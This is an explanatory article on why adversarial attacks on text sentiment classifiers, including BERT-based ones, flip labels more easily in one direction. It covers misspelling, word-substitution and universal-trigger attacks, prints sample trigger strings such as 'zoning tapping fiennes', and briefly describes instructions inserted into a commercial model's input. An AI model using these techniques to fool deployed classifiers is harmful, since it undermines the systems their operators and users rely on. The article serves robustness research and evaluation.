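# Directional asymmetry in adversarial attacks on text sentiment classifiers

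## What does it mean for an attack to favour one label, and how is that measured?

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels a text, such as a film review, by the attitude it expresses, most often "positive" or "negative". An adversarial attack is a method for finding small edits that change the classifier's label even though a human reader would see no change of attitude. An attack may turn most negative reviews into "positive" but fail on most of the positive ones. Directional asymmetry is the difference between how easily an attack flips the label from A to B and how easily it flips it from B to A. The favoured label varies with the model, the dataset and the attack, so the direction found in one experiment may not hold in another.

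### Classifiers and adversarial examples

Most current classifiers are neural networks. The network converts the text into a long list of numbers, its representation, and then reduces that list to a score for each label. With two labels one score is enough. Write $s(x)$ for the probability of "positive" that the classifier computes for a text $x$. The classifier compares it with a threshold, usually 0.5:

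$$F(x)=\begin{cases}\text{positive} & \text{if } s(x)\ge 0.5\\ \text{negative} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The decision boundary is the set of representations at which the classifier's label switches, and a text's margin is the distance from its representation to that boundary. Sensitivity is how far the classifier's score can move for a given size of permitted edit. An edit flips a text's label when it moves the representation across the boundary, so a text can be an easy target because its margin is small or because its sensitivity is high.

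Developers train the network on texts that people have already labelled. If one label has more examples than another, the training data have a class imbalance. The classifier must label every text, even a blank one or a string of nonsense. Its default label is the one it tends to give when a text contains little or no evidence it can use.

An adversarial example is a text that someone has altered so that the classifier changes its label although a human reader would not. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, write this as two conditions on the original text $x$ and the altered text $x'$:

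$$F(x')\neq F(x)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Sim}(x,x')\ge\epsilon$$

Here Sim is a computed similarity between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is the lowest similarity the attacker accepts. The second condition is an imperfect substitute for a human reader's judgement. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a classifier built on BERT, a language model from Google, scored "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. With "spotless" in place of "perfect", it scored the phrase as negative with 100% confidence.

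### Four kinds of attack

*A Survey of Adversarial Attacks* (Vázquez-Hernández, Morales-Rosales and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks on sentiment models partly by whether they edit characters, words or whole sentences. Four kinds are relevant here.

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words. It ranks the words by their influence on the score, then swaps, replaces, deletes or inserts letters in the most influential ones ("Artist" becomes "Artsit"). A classifier with a fixed vocabulary usually has no entry for the misspelled word and treats it as "unknown".

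TextFooler, a word-substitution attack by Jin and colleagues, deletes each word in turn to measure how much the classifier's score depends on it. It then replaces the most influential words with near-synonyms of the same part of speech until the label changes.

A **universal trigger** is a short word sequence that changes a classifier's label for many different texts when an attacker adds it to them. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for triggers using the model's gradients, which indicate how each possible replacement word would change its error. One trigger they found, "zoning tapping fiennes", causes the model to label many positive reviews negative.

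In a **paraphrase** attack, the attacker rewords whole sentences and keeps a version that changes the label. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a simple version of this as a baseline for stronger attacks. A language model reworded each text four times independently, with no feedback from the model under attack.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs a label the attacker has chosen, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. In Morris and colleagues' software, the two differ only in what the search optimises. The untargeted version minimises the score of the correct label, and the targeted version maximises the score of a chosen incorrect one.

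With two labels, searching for a change that lowers the probability of one label is the same as searching for a change that raises the probability of the other, because the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" add up to 1. Two surveys, *Adversarial Examples* (2017) and *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), state this equivalence for binary classifiers in general.

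With three or more labels, making a classifier wrong is no longer the same as making it choose a particular label. Suppose a classifier gives a review probabilities of 0.50 for "positive", 0.35 for "neutral" and 0.15 for "negative". An untargeted attack succeeds as soon as either of the other labels overtakes "positive", and "neutral" is much closer. An attack aimed at "negative" has to raise that label above both of the others. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) points out that every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, but not the reverse. All the attacks it compared did worse when they had to reach a particular label. Lan and colleagues measured this difference by inserting instructions into the input of Jev, a commercial model that picks one option from a supplied list. Over a broad mix of tasks, the instructions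 made 46.3% of the decisions wrong and produced the attacker's chosen answer in 41.9%.

The equivalence for two labels holds for one text at a time. Over a whole dataset, the attacker still chooses a direction by choosing which texts to attack, and in some applications only one direction matters. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of malware detection, where defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) tested a spam filter by editing only spam messages, and none of the edits made the filter accept spam as legitimate mail. Without the same edits on legitimate messages, that result cannot show whether the filter is easier to fool in one direction than the other.

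### Two measures of direction

Let $N_A$ be the number of texts with true label A that the model labels correctly before the attack, and let $K_{A\to B}$ be the number of those that the attack flips to B. With two labels, the class-conditional attack success rate for A is

$$r_A=\frac{K_{A\to B}}{N_A}.$$

The directional asymmetry is the difference between $r_A$ and $r_B$, though some prefer the ratio. With three labels there are six rates, one for each combination of a starting label and a different final label.

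The flip share starts from the flips instead of the texts. Among all successful flips, it is the share that ends in a given label. For "negative" in the two-label case it is

$$q_{\text{neg}}=\frac{K_{\text{pos}\to\text{neg}}}{K_{\text{pos}\to\text{neg}}+K_{\text{neg}\to\text{pos}}}=\frac{N_{\text{pos}}\,r_{\text{pos}}}{N_{\text{pos}}\,r_{\text{pos}}+N_{\text{neg}}\,r_{\text{neg}}}.$$

Because this formula includes the class sizes, the two measures can give opposite results. For example, a test set might have 900 correctly labelled positive texts and 100 correctly labelled negative ones, and an attack might succeed on 30% of the positive texts and 60% of the negative ones.

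| True label | Correct before attack | Success rate | Flips | Share of all flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 900 | 30% | 270, to "negative" | 82% |
| Negative | 100 | 60% | 60, to "positive" | 18% |

About 82% of the flips end in "negative", even though negative texts are twice as easy to flip. This is because there are nine times as many positive texts, which at half the success rate produce 9 × ½ = 4.5 times as many flips (270 versus 60). With 500 texts of each kind, the same classifier and the same two success rates, the attack would produce 150 flips to "negative" and 300 to "positive". The share ending in "negative" would then fall to a third.

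A company that wants to know which kind of false label will be more common in its reports needs the flip share, calculated for the mix of texts it receives. The class-conditional rates are the right measure of which direction is easier.

An attack's success rate in one direction does not determine its rate in the other. *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) shows this with image generators, using pairs of prompts attacked in both directions. Attacks meant to turn a swan swimming in a lake into a horse failed ten times out of ten, while the reverse succeeded at a rate of 0.9. For a man and a woman reading in a library, the two rates were 0.7 and 0.5, and for a dragon and a knight beside a treasure chest, attacks failed in both directions. Sentiment experiments rarely have such closely matched pairs. Their two rates come from different texts, so a gap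 between them may reflect how people write praise and complaint as well as how the classifier works.

### What overall rates and accuracy leave out

Most studies report one success rate for the whole test set. In the example above, it is 330 flips out of 1,000 texts, or 33%. An attack that flips 36% of the positive texts and 6% of the negative ones also produces 330 flips, but it favours the opposite direction. The overall rate is an average of the class rates weighted by class size, so many different pairs of class rates give the same figure. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) uses the same identity for a different robustness score on image classifiers. Splitting that score by class showed that "cat" was the weakest class in 76% of the models tested on one standard set of small images, which could not be seen from the overall score.

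Accuracy after an attack causes a different problem. If the attack touches only texts that the model first labels correctly, then for each class

$$\text{accuracy after attack}=\text{clean accuracy}\times(1-r),$$

where clean accuracy is the accuracy on unaltered texts. Suppose clean accuracy is 95% on positive texts and 75% on negative ones, and the attack flips 40% of the correctly labelled positives and 30% of the correctly labelled negatives. Accuracy falls to 57% on positive texts and 52.5% on negative ones. The negative class looks weaker after the attack, but it was the harder one to flip. Unequal clean accuracy is common enough. The spam filter of Hummel and colleagues was right on 98.75% of its test messages, and that figure combined 485 of 487 legitimate messages with only 66 of 71 spam messages.

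An early by-class result for misspellings has this weakness. Gao and colleagues report that their attack cut accuracy to 20% on negative samples and 60% on positive ones. If both classes had started at 95%, the success rates would be about 79% and 37%. Different starting accuracies would change the size of that gap but would be very unlikely to reverse it, because the two rates would be equal only if clean accuracy on negative samples were a third of that on positive ones, which is not believable for a working classifier.

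Wallace and colleagues do give clean accuracy for each class. Their best three-word triggers took accuracy on positive examples from 86.2% to 29.1%, and on negative examples from 86.6% to 23.6%. By the formula above, that is a success rate of roughly 66% towards "negative" and 73% towards "positive". (Roughly, because a trigger goes in front of every text, including those the model already had wrong.)

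Papers calculate "attack success rate" with different denominators. Lan and colleagues divide by the texts that the model first labels correctly. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides by the whole test set, and *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) divides by all the texts that the attacker altered. The choice can create an apparent asymmetry between directions. Suppose a model's clean accuracy is 95% on one class and 75% on the other, and an attack flips 40% of the correctly labelled texts in each. Dividing by all the texts in each class gives success rates of 38% and 30%, an eight-point gap that comes entirely from clean accuracy. In the context of attacks on chatbots, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two success rates are comparable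 only if they estimate comparable quantities. For sentiment attacks, this requires the same denominator, limit on edits and set of permitted words in both directions.

### What a full report contains

To judge whether an attack favours one label, a reader needs its success rate on each class, the number of texts used to calculate each rate, and the classifier's accuracy on each class before the attack. The reader can then calculate what share of the flips went in each direction.

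The number of edits should be reported alongside each class's success rate, because a strong attack can push both rates to 100%. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler cut one classifier's accuracy on long film reviews from 89.2% to 0.0% while changing 3.5% of the words on average. When every text flips, any remaining asymmetry lies in how much editing each class needed. Carlini and colleagues describe a suitable measure, the mean or median size of the smallest change that makes the model err. For text, the measured size is usually an upper bound, since the search may miss a smaller edit. The measure should also include texts that the attack failed to flip, because averaging over successes alone drops the hardest texts and can make the more resistant class look easy to attack. One option is to take a median that places the failures above the edit limit.

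A measure of asymmetry needs to discount some flips. Jev sometimes gives different answers to identical input, and a classifier that is less consistent on one class will show an asymmetry even without an attack. Lan and colleagues therefore sent each unchanged request to Jev eight times. They also had two other language models label the altered texts. On 50 sentences from film reviews, the attack success rate against Jev in one answer format fell from 93.9% to 73.5% when a flip counted only if both other models still gave the original label.

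The last step is to calculate an uncertainty interval for each class's success rate. The rate is a proportion, so standard formulas apply. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), a study of attacks on models that read images, uses the Wilson interval, which stays reliable in small samples, and gives 54.2% to 72.7% around a rate of 64% on 100 trials. The same formula puts the 30% in the example above between 27% and 33%, and the 60% between 50% and 69%. The smaller class has a much wider interval, but the gap between the classes is still clear. In a smaller study, it might not be. If a test set of 50 sentences splits evenly, a rate of 60% on one half has an interval from 41% to 77%, and an asymmetry of ten or fifteen points would be indistinguishable from chance.

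## Why can misspelling or removing words favour one label?

Misspelling or deleting a word removes evidence from a text, and the classifier must still choose a label based on what is left. If it tends to choose "negative" when evidence is scarce, the attack will flip many positive texts and few negative ones. If it tends to choose "positive", the attack will flip mostly negative texts instead. DeepWordBug, the misspelling attack, is a useful case because its inventors published a result for each class and suggested a cause.

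### How DeepWordBug ranks and misspells words

DeepWordBug needs only the scores that the classifier outputs. Gao and colleagues tried four ways of using them to rank the words. The simplest replaces one word at a time with "unknown". If $p(x)$ is the probability of the text's correct label, the score of the $i$-th word is

$$R(x_i)=p(x_1,\dots,x_i,\dots,x_n)-p(x_1,\dots,\text{unknown},\dots,x_n).$$

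The other three use shortened texts. A "head" score compares the output for the first $i$ words with the output for the first $i-1$. A "tail" score compares the output for the text from word $i$ onwards with the output for the text from word $i+1$ onwards. The combined score is the head score plus a weighted tail score.

The published algorithm then works down the ranking until it reaches its limit on letter edits (30 in the main experiments), even if the label has already changed.

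One wrong letter is usually enough to make a word unrecognizable to the classifier. The main target was an LSTM, a network that processes a text one word at a time. Each word in its fixed vocabulary has its own vector, and all other words share the "unknown" vector. There are about 8 billion possible strings of seven letters, but such a vocabulary often holds no more than 50,000 words, so a misspelling rarely produces another word in the vocabulary. "Wonderfull" and "dreadfull" therefore enter the network as the same vector. This is also why the kind of misspelling hardly mattered. Gao and colleagues also varied the vocabulary size from 5,000 to 20,000 words, which made little difference.

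### The result for each class

The LSTM's accuracy under attack, given earlier, was 20% on negative samples and 60% on positive ones. The paper does not name the dataset behind these two numbers, so we cannot conclude from them that misspellings turn bad reviews into good ones more easily than the reverse. The experiments covered eight datasets, including two-label reviews from Amazon and Yelp and a collection of spam and legitimate email from the energy company Enron. "Negative" could therefore mean an unfavourable review or a message that is not spam.

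The 20% and 60% class accuracies should not be used as evidence about sentiment unless someone identifies the dataset they come from. The discussion after the result is about the Enron email data and offers a finding from those data as a possible reason for the gap between the classes. Overall accuracy does not identify the dataset. If the two classes were equally large, it would be 40%, but the attack with the same ranking score left accuracy at 36.2% on Amazon reviews, 46.2% on Yelp reviews and 48.1% on Enron email.

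In the Enron data, 70% of the occurrences of the "unknown" token are in spam. A network trained on these emails can learn that "unknown" is a sign of spam, and every misspelling then adds another. Gao and colleagues conclude that their attack is better at making legitimate mail look like spam than the reverse. If "negative" meant "not spam", the 20% and 60% fit this explanation. But they measured the 70% for spam, not for sentiment. They also charted how "unknown" divides between the classes in all eight datasets, including the reviews, but in the text they compare only two, reporting a large bias in the Enron data and a very small one in a dataset of news topics.

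A naive Bayes filter, an older type of spam classifier, multiplies together the evidence from separate words. If spam contains 70% of the "unknown" tokens but only half of all the words in the dataset, each "unknown" multiplies the odds of spam by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and ten misspellings multiply them by about 4,800. If spam also contained 70% of all the words, an "unknown" would not change the odds. An LSTM may not behave like this.

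A baseline in the same paper, in which Gao and colleagues misspelled words chosen at random, gives some indirect evidence. Most of these words have little to do with the label. Accuracy fell only slightly on Amazon reviews (95.5% to 93.9%) and Yelp reviews (95.9% to 95.4%), but on Enron email it fell from 96.4% to 67.8%. This happened even though the emails were longer on average, so the same limit on edits affected a smaller share of their words. For a second model, which processed individual characters, the attack replaced letters with spaces. Spaces are common in both spam and legitimate mail, and random edits cut that model's Enron accuracy only from 95.6% to 85.5%.

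One would expect this pattern if "unknown" shifted predictions strongly towards spam and only weakly, if at all, towards either sentiment. The baseline results are not split by class, so they cannot confirm the direction. They also cannot rule out a small shift in the review models, because random misspelling leaves most of the important words in place, and a small shift has its largest effect when those words are gone.

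### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gives each word a fixed score, adds the scores, and labels the text positive if the total is at least 0. "Wonderful" scores +2.0, "dreadful" scores −2.0, an unknown word scores −0.3, and the other words in the two texts below score 0.

| Text | Score before | Score after misspelling | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A wonderful film" | +2.0 | −0.3 | Negative (flipped) |
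| "A dreadful film" | −2.0 | −0.3 | Negative (unchanged) |

Both misspellings move the score a long way, by 2.3 and 1.7 points, but the outcomes differ because of where the score ends up. An unknown word worth −0.01 would produce the same two labels.

An attack of this kind can still succeed in the harder direction, from negative to positive, because real reviews often contain evidence for both sides. For example, a negative review might contain "dreadful" and "fun", with "fun" scoring +1.0 and the whole review scoring −1.0. Misspelling "dreadful" raises the total to +0.7, so the label flips to positive. If the attack then misspells three neutral words, the total falls to −0.2 and the label flips back. An attack that always uses its full allowance, as DeepWordBug's published algorithm does, can therefore flip a negative text to positive and then back again. On a positive text, misspelling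 more neutral words can only help the attack.

In general, let $b$ be the score of an empty text, $w_i$ the score of word $i$, $u$ the score of an unknown word, and $M$ the set of $k$ words that the attack misspells. The new score is

$$\text{score}(x')=b+\sum_{i\notin M}w_i+k\,u.$$

When no informative word is left, the score is $b+ku$, and its sign gives the default label. The default can depend on how many unknown words the text contains. With $b=+1.0$ and $u=-0.3$, an empty text is positive, a text with three unknown words is still positive (+0.1), and one with four is negative (−0.2).

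Deleting a word removes $w_i$ without adding $u$. For the classifier with $b=+1.0$, deleting words favours "positive", while misspelling many words favours "negative". A result for one kind of edit therefore does not apply to the other, even on the same model.

A neural network, like a model that only adds up word scores, has to output a label even when the evidence is missing. Which label it outputs depends on its training. For instance, unknown words would lean towards "negative" if dissatisfied customers made more typing errors or used more unusual words. This is plausible but needs checking in each dataset. Label proportions in the training data can also shift the default.

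### Models that split words into pieces

BERT and most current language models split an unfamiliar word into shorter pieces that are in the vocabulary, down to single letters if necessary, instead of replacing it with "unknown". "Wonderfull" might keep "wonderful" as one of its pieces and lose little of its meaning, while "wodnerful" might break into several fragments with no obvious sentiment. Each fragment has its own vector, learned from all the other words that contain it, so different misspellings can push the classifier towards different labels. These models have no direct equivalent of the count of "unknown" tokens for Enron.

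A tester can still look for the default label by giving the model an empty text, a string of random words, or a row of mask tokens (the placeholders for hidden words in BERT's training). The model may label these inputs differently. An empty text is unusual for a model trained on complete reviews, and its label may not show how the model treats a review with six damaged words.

*Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure that comes closer to the conditions of an attack. It defines the flip capability $\kappa(w)$ of each vocabulary word $w$ as the share of correctly labelled sentences whose label can be changed by replacing one word with $w$. For 95% of words, the share was at least 6.5%. Much of this could be due to loss of evidence, since the new word replaces an old one.

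Xu and colleagues define $\kappa$ over all classes together. Calculating it separately for positive and negative sentences, then averaging over the vocabulary, would show which label the classifier tends to assign when an arbitrary word replaces an informative one. Their search procedure already counts how many flips each word causes in each class, so the split would require little extra computation.

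### Language models prompted to classify

The best evidence on default labels comes from language models prompted to classify text without further training for the task. The prompt may include a few labelled examples, and the model computes a probability for each possible answer. *Beyond Performance* (2024) uses the term "label bias" for a tendency to give certain answers a higher probability regardless of the input text. Suspected sources of this bias include the words used for the labels, the choice and order of the examples, and general features of the texts in the task.

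*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) introduced a simple way to estimate this bias. The prompt contains ordinary examples, such as "Subpar acting" with the label "Negative" and "Beautiful film" with the label "Positive". The tester replaces the text to be classified with a content-free input such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give both labels a probability of 0.5. The paper averaged the probabilities for "N/A", a mask token and an empty string. Changing the examples, their order or the prompt format changed the result, so the default label depends on both the model and the prompt.

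*RBCorr* (2026) describes the resulting correction as equivalent to dividing each label's probability by its average on the content-free inputs. Suppose a model assigns average probabilities of 0.7 to "positive" and 0.3 to "negative" on these inputs, and 0.6 and 0.4 on a review. Division produces 0.86 and 1.33, which rescale to 39% and 61%, so the corrected label is "negative". Without the correction, an attacker who wants "positive" may only have to make the review uninformative, while one who wants "negative" has to supply or preserve evidence for it.

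Inputs that seem empty are not always neutral. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) found that correcting GPT-J, an open language model, with "N/A" systematically biased it towards "positive" in sentiment tasks. The correction divides by the probabilities for "N/A", so it probably overshot because GPT-J's answer to "N/A" was itself too negative. If so, "N/A" resembles the unknown word worth −0.3 in the worked example. Replacing "N/A" with a single random English word improved GPT-J's overall performance.

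The choice of input also matters in other tasks. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that "N/A" pushed a model towards "entailment" when the model had to judge whether an answer followed from a question, probably because "N/A" replaced both the question and the answer, making them identical.

*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* reduced label bias more by using random words from the task's own texts, in strings about as long as a typical input, than by using random English words. Random English words could not remove the bias that came from the subject area's vocabulary. This matters for attacks because a film review with its words of praise misspelled still contains "director", "scene" and "plot", so the relevant default label is the one the model gives to that kind of leftover text. None of these studies attacked the classifiers, so the step from label bias to unequal attack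 success is an inference.

### Replacing words with rarer ones

Replacing a word can also remove evidence if the new word is so rare that the model has learned little about it. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues counted how often the original words and their substitutes occurred in the training data in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020). They attacked RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, on long film reviews (IMDb) and single sentences from film reviews (SST-2). The table compares random synonym replacement with PWWS, an attack that searches for the synonyms that most reduce the model's confidence in the correct label. Frequencies are given as averages of their natural logarithms.

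| Dataset | Method | Original words | Substitutes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Random synonyms | 7.6 | 3.4 | 93.4% | 87.3% |
| IMDb | PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 93.4% | 41.0% |
| SST-2 | Random synonyms | 5.4 | 2.1 | 94.9% | 87.2% |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 4.8 | 2.9 | 94.9% | 57.4% |

The substitutes PWWS chose were typically about 12 times rarer than the words they replaced on IMDb and 7 times rarer on SST-2. Some did not occur in the training data. Leaving those out shrank the gap, especially on SST-2, but did not close it.

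Random replacement lowered word frequency even more but did far less damage, so rarity alone cannot explain why the attack succeeds. Synonym lists contain many uncommon words, so almost any method that draws on them will make a text's words rarer. A successful attack has to find the replacements that affect the model's prediction.

Mozes and colleagues replaced rare words with more common near-synonyms, which brought accuracy under PWWS back up to 75.4% on IMDb and 78.2% on SST-2. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitutions Without Performance Sacrifice* (2021) also found that replacing rare words with common ones makes such models more robust. But the common synonym is sometimes the original word, so the recovery can't be attributed to rarity alone. In one of Mozes and colleagues' examples, PWWS turned a "smart sweet" romantic comedy into an "impertinent odoriferous"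 one, and the label changed from positive to negative. The defence restored both original words, which are more flattering than the replacements as well as more common.

If rare words act like weaker versions of "unknown", they should favour the default label. Mozes and colleagues did not separate positive from negative texts, so their data do not show whether this happens.

### Recent word-level attacks

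In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) ran a modified TextFooler many times on IMDb reviews, recorded which substitutions flipped the label, and built separate lists for positive and negative texts. They then reversed every substitution on the positive list and compared the result with the negative list. Only 5.37% of the combined entries appeared on both. For example, changing "brilliant" to "brainy" helps to flip a positive review, but changing "brainy" to "brilliant" is not as effective on negative reviews. Enhos and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to the rarity of some words, since an attacker can only replace "brainy" in reviews that contain it.

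These lists show that the two directions depend on different words, but not which direction is easier. The attack succeeded on 99.70% of texts, and Enhos and colleagues do not report the rate separately for each class. Even if every failure were in one of two equally large classes, their success rates would differ by only 0.6 percentage points. Any sizeable asymmetry would have to be in the share of words changed, which averaged 5.35% of each text across both classes.

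The researchers also checked whether their attack worked simply by making sentences unnatural. Among 500 altered sentences, the classifier still labelled many very unusual ones correctly but changed its label for some fluent ones. This is further evidence that rarity is not a complete explanation.

*Breaking BERT* (Subedi, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested its attack only on tweets that a BERT model had classified as negative, so there is no matching rate for positive tweets. The attack succeeded on 5,046 tweets, or 64.86%, with an average of two word replacements. This is not a class-conditional success rate as defined earlier, because the denominator includes tweets that the model had wrongly classified as negative. An attack also counted as successful if the label stayed negative but the model's confidence fell below 0.5. The model's accuracy dropped by about 10 percentage points. If that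 figure refers to all 27,481 tweets in the dataset, it corresponds to about 2,760 additional errors, little more than half the number of reported successes.

Some of the replacements added evidence as well as removing it. In one tweet, Subedi and colleagues' attack changed "pretty bad quality" to "awesomely iffy quality". "Iffy" weakens the complaint, while "awesomely" usually expresses praise. An attack that can use such words can push a text away from the default label as well as towards it.

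## How do the attacker's objective and permitted words decide which label wins?

A universal trigger only adds words to a text, so those words must supply the evidence that flips the label. Its success in each direction depends on what the search for the trigger optimises and which words it may use. Most of the experiments use SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and their results differ on which direction is easier.

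### How the search for a trigger works

Wallace and colleagues run a separate search for each direction. To turn positive reviews negative, they take a batch of positive reviews $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and look for the trigger $t$ that minimises the average loss for the target label, here "negative":

$$L(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}-\log p(\text{target}\mid t;x_j)$$

Here $t;x_j$ is the trigger followed by the review. The loss is small when the classifier gives the target label a high probability. The search in the other direction uses negative reviews and the target "positive".

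One SST-2 vocabulary has about 17,000 words, which makes roughly five trillion three-word triggers. Nobody can try them all, so the search relies on an estimate. Let $e_i$ be the vector of the trigger's $i$-th word and $g_i$ the gradient of the average loss with respect to that vector. Replacing the word with another whose vector is $e'$ changes the loss by approximately

$$\Delta L\approx(e'-e_i)^{\top}g_i.$$

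This first-order estimate treats the loss as if it changed at a constant rate between the two words. That holds for tiny steps, but swapping one word for another is a large step, so Wallace and colleagues use the estimate only to draw up a shortlist. They start with "the the the", estimate the effect of every word in the vocabulary at one position, and take the 20 most promising. They compute the true loss with each of the 20 in place, keep the best, and move to the next position. They repeat this cycle on new batches. They build the triggers on the development set and measure their effect on the test set.

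One trigger can work on many reviews only if their gradients point in similar directions, and they seem to. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, ran the search with a single review, adding small variations to its vectors to steady the gradient. On SST-2, 16 of their 21 trigger words also appeared in triggers from the standard search. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *MINIMAL*, used no real reviews. They generated artificial ones that the classifier labelled with high confidence (one begins "energizes energizes captivated"), then searched for triggers on those. The results were as strong as with real data. A trigger therefore depends mostly on what the classifier has learned about words, and much less on the reviews used to find it.

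A trigger can have a lower average loss than another and still flip fewer reviews. Suppose trigger A gives the target label a probability of 0.45 on each of ten reviews. It flips none of them, and its average loss is 0.80. Trigger B gives the target label a probability of 0.99 on nine reviews and 0.0001 on the tenth. It flips nine, but its average loss is 0.93, so a search that minimises the loss would keep A. If one class contains a few reviews that the classifier labels with extremely high confidence, the search against that class could end with a trigger that flips fewer reviews than the best one the vocabulary allows. None of the trigger studies checked for this.

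### When a paper reports one direction

The best-known sentiment trigger, "zoning tapping fiennes", turns positive reviews negative. Wallace and colleagues' worked examples for sentiment all go in that direction, as does their test of trigger length, in which one word cut accuracy on positive reviews to 46% and ten words cut it to 13%. On their own, these results would suggest that positive reviews are easier to attack than negative ones.

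The reverse trigger, "comedy comedy blutarsky", was slightly stronger, with a success rate of about 73% compared with 66%. Wallace and colleagues also attacked a classifier that uses ELMo, a language model that processes words letter by letter, by adding a single four-character string. Accuracy fell from 89.1% to 51.5% on positive reviews and from 90.1% to 52.2% on negative ones, a success rate of 42% in both directions.

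For sentiment, the abstract of *MINIMAL* reports only that accuracy on positive reviews fell from 93.6% to 9.6%. The full results show that accuracy on negative reviews also fell, from 80.3% to 8.1%. Both are relative falls of about 90%, so these results show no directional asymmetry.

Li and colleagues attacked 24 sentiment classifiers, 12 trained on SST-2 and 12 on Yelp reviews, and published success rates only for triggers meant to produce the label "negative". These rates ranged from 10% to 100% with the standard search. Even a 100% rate doesn't show an asymmetry, because the same classifier might have been just as easy to push towards "positive".

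### Triggers without sentiment words

Flipping a classifier's label by adding "amazing" to the front of a complaint is not very interesting, so Wallace and colleagues banned every word on a published list of sentiment words. Several later studies adopted the same list.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, kept the ban and also required the trigger to read like ordinary English. They used a generator that turns random numbers into a short phrase, and adjusted the numbers by gradient search until the phrase raised the loss of the target classifier, an LSTM trained on SST-2. From 256 searches, they picked the phrase with the best combination of attack strength and fluency.

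With eight-word triggers, their method cut accuracy from 89.00% to 26.95% on positive reviews and from 82.57% to 8.55% on negative ones. On the same classifier, Wallace and colleagues' method cut it to 15.51% and 2.85%. Negative reviews were easier to flip with both methods. Relative to its starting level, accuracy fell 90% on negative reviews and 70% on positive ones with the fluent triggers, and 97% and 83% with Wallace and colleagues' triggers.

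Song and colleagues also tried shorter triggers and two simple attacks that use no gradient. One attack picks the best of 256 random phrases from the generator, and the other picks the best of 256 random strings of words. The table gives the relative fall in accuracy for each, with positive reviews before the slash and negative reviews after it.

| Attack | 3 words | 5 words | 8 words |
|---|---|---|---|
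| Fluent phrases, gradient search | 52% / 76% | 71% / 79% | 70% / 90% |
| Any words, gradient search | 79% / 89% | 88% / 94% | 83% / 97% |
| Fluent phrases, best of 256 at random | 39% / 19% | 44% / 47% | 51% / 52% |
| Any words, best of 256 at random | 45% / 60% | 47% / 71% | 53% / 76% |

Every figure comes from the same classifier and test sentences, so the differences between rows are due to the attacks. Negative reviews are the easier target in most of the table. With random fluent phrases, however, the gap almost disappears at five and eight words, and at three words positive reviews are easier to attack.

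The fluency requirement also weakened the attack more on positive reviews than on negative ones. With gradient search and three words, it lowered the relative fall by 27 points on positive reviews and by 13 on negative ones. The reduction was also larger on positive reviews at five and eight words, though only slightly at five. One possible reason is that a generator trained on news text more readily produces phrases that resemble praise, but Song and colleagues did not test this. The two attacks also search in different ways, so fluency may not be the only cause.

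The test set has 1,821 sentences, so a 20-point gap is very unlikely to be sampling error. Chance in the trigger search is a bigger concern. With both gradient methods, lengthening the trigger from five words to eight made it slightly weaker against positive reviews, although a longer trigger should be at least as strong. Among the 256 eight-word candidates against negative reviews, accuracy after the attack averaged 23%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each figure in the table comes from one selected trigger, so a gap of about five points is not good evidence of a real difference.

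The classifier may have contributed too. It mislabelled 17% of negative reviews as positive but only 11% of positive reviews as negative, and a bias towards "positive" would help an attacker who wants that label. Class imbalance in the training data can't explain much of this bias, because the linguist Potts counts 3,610 positive and 3,310 negative sentences in the SST-2 training set. Such a bias also doesn't guarantee an asymmetry, since the classifier in *MINIMAL* had a larger bias and flipped equally often in both directions.

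### Triggers with sentiment words

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attacked an SST-2 classifier without banning sentiment words. Its method starts from Wallace and colleagues' search, keeps only words that fit common grammatical patterns such as adverb-adjective-noun, and penalises sequences to which a language model assigns low probability. It produced "irredeemably disgusting garbage" for positive reviews and "wondrously radiant vitality" for negative ones.

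Before the attack, accuracy was 0.91 on positive reviews and 0.89 on negative ones. The table shows what was left.

| Trigger | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Relative falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their method | 0.04 | 0.12 | 96% / 86% |
| Wallace and colleagues' method | 0.086 | 0.093 | 91% / 90% |
| Random words, selected by loss | 0.11 | 0.20 | 88% / 77% |
| Frequent words of the target class | 0.38 | 0.44 | 58% / 51% |
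| "bad bad bad" / "positive positive" | 0.38 | 0.47 | 58% / 47% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.68 | 0.39 | 25% / 56% |

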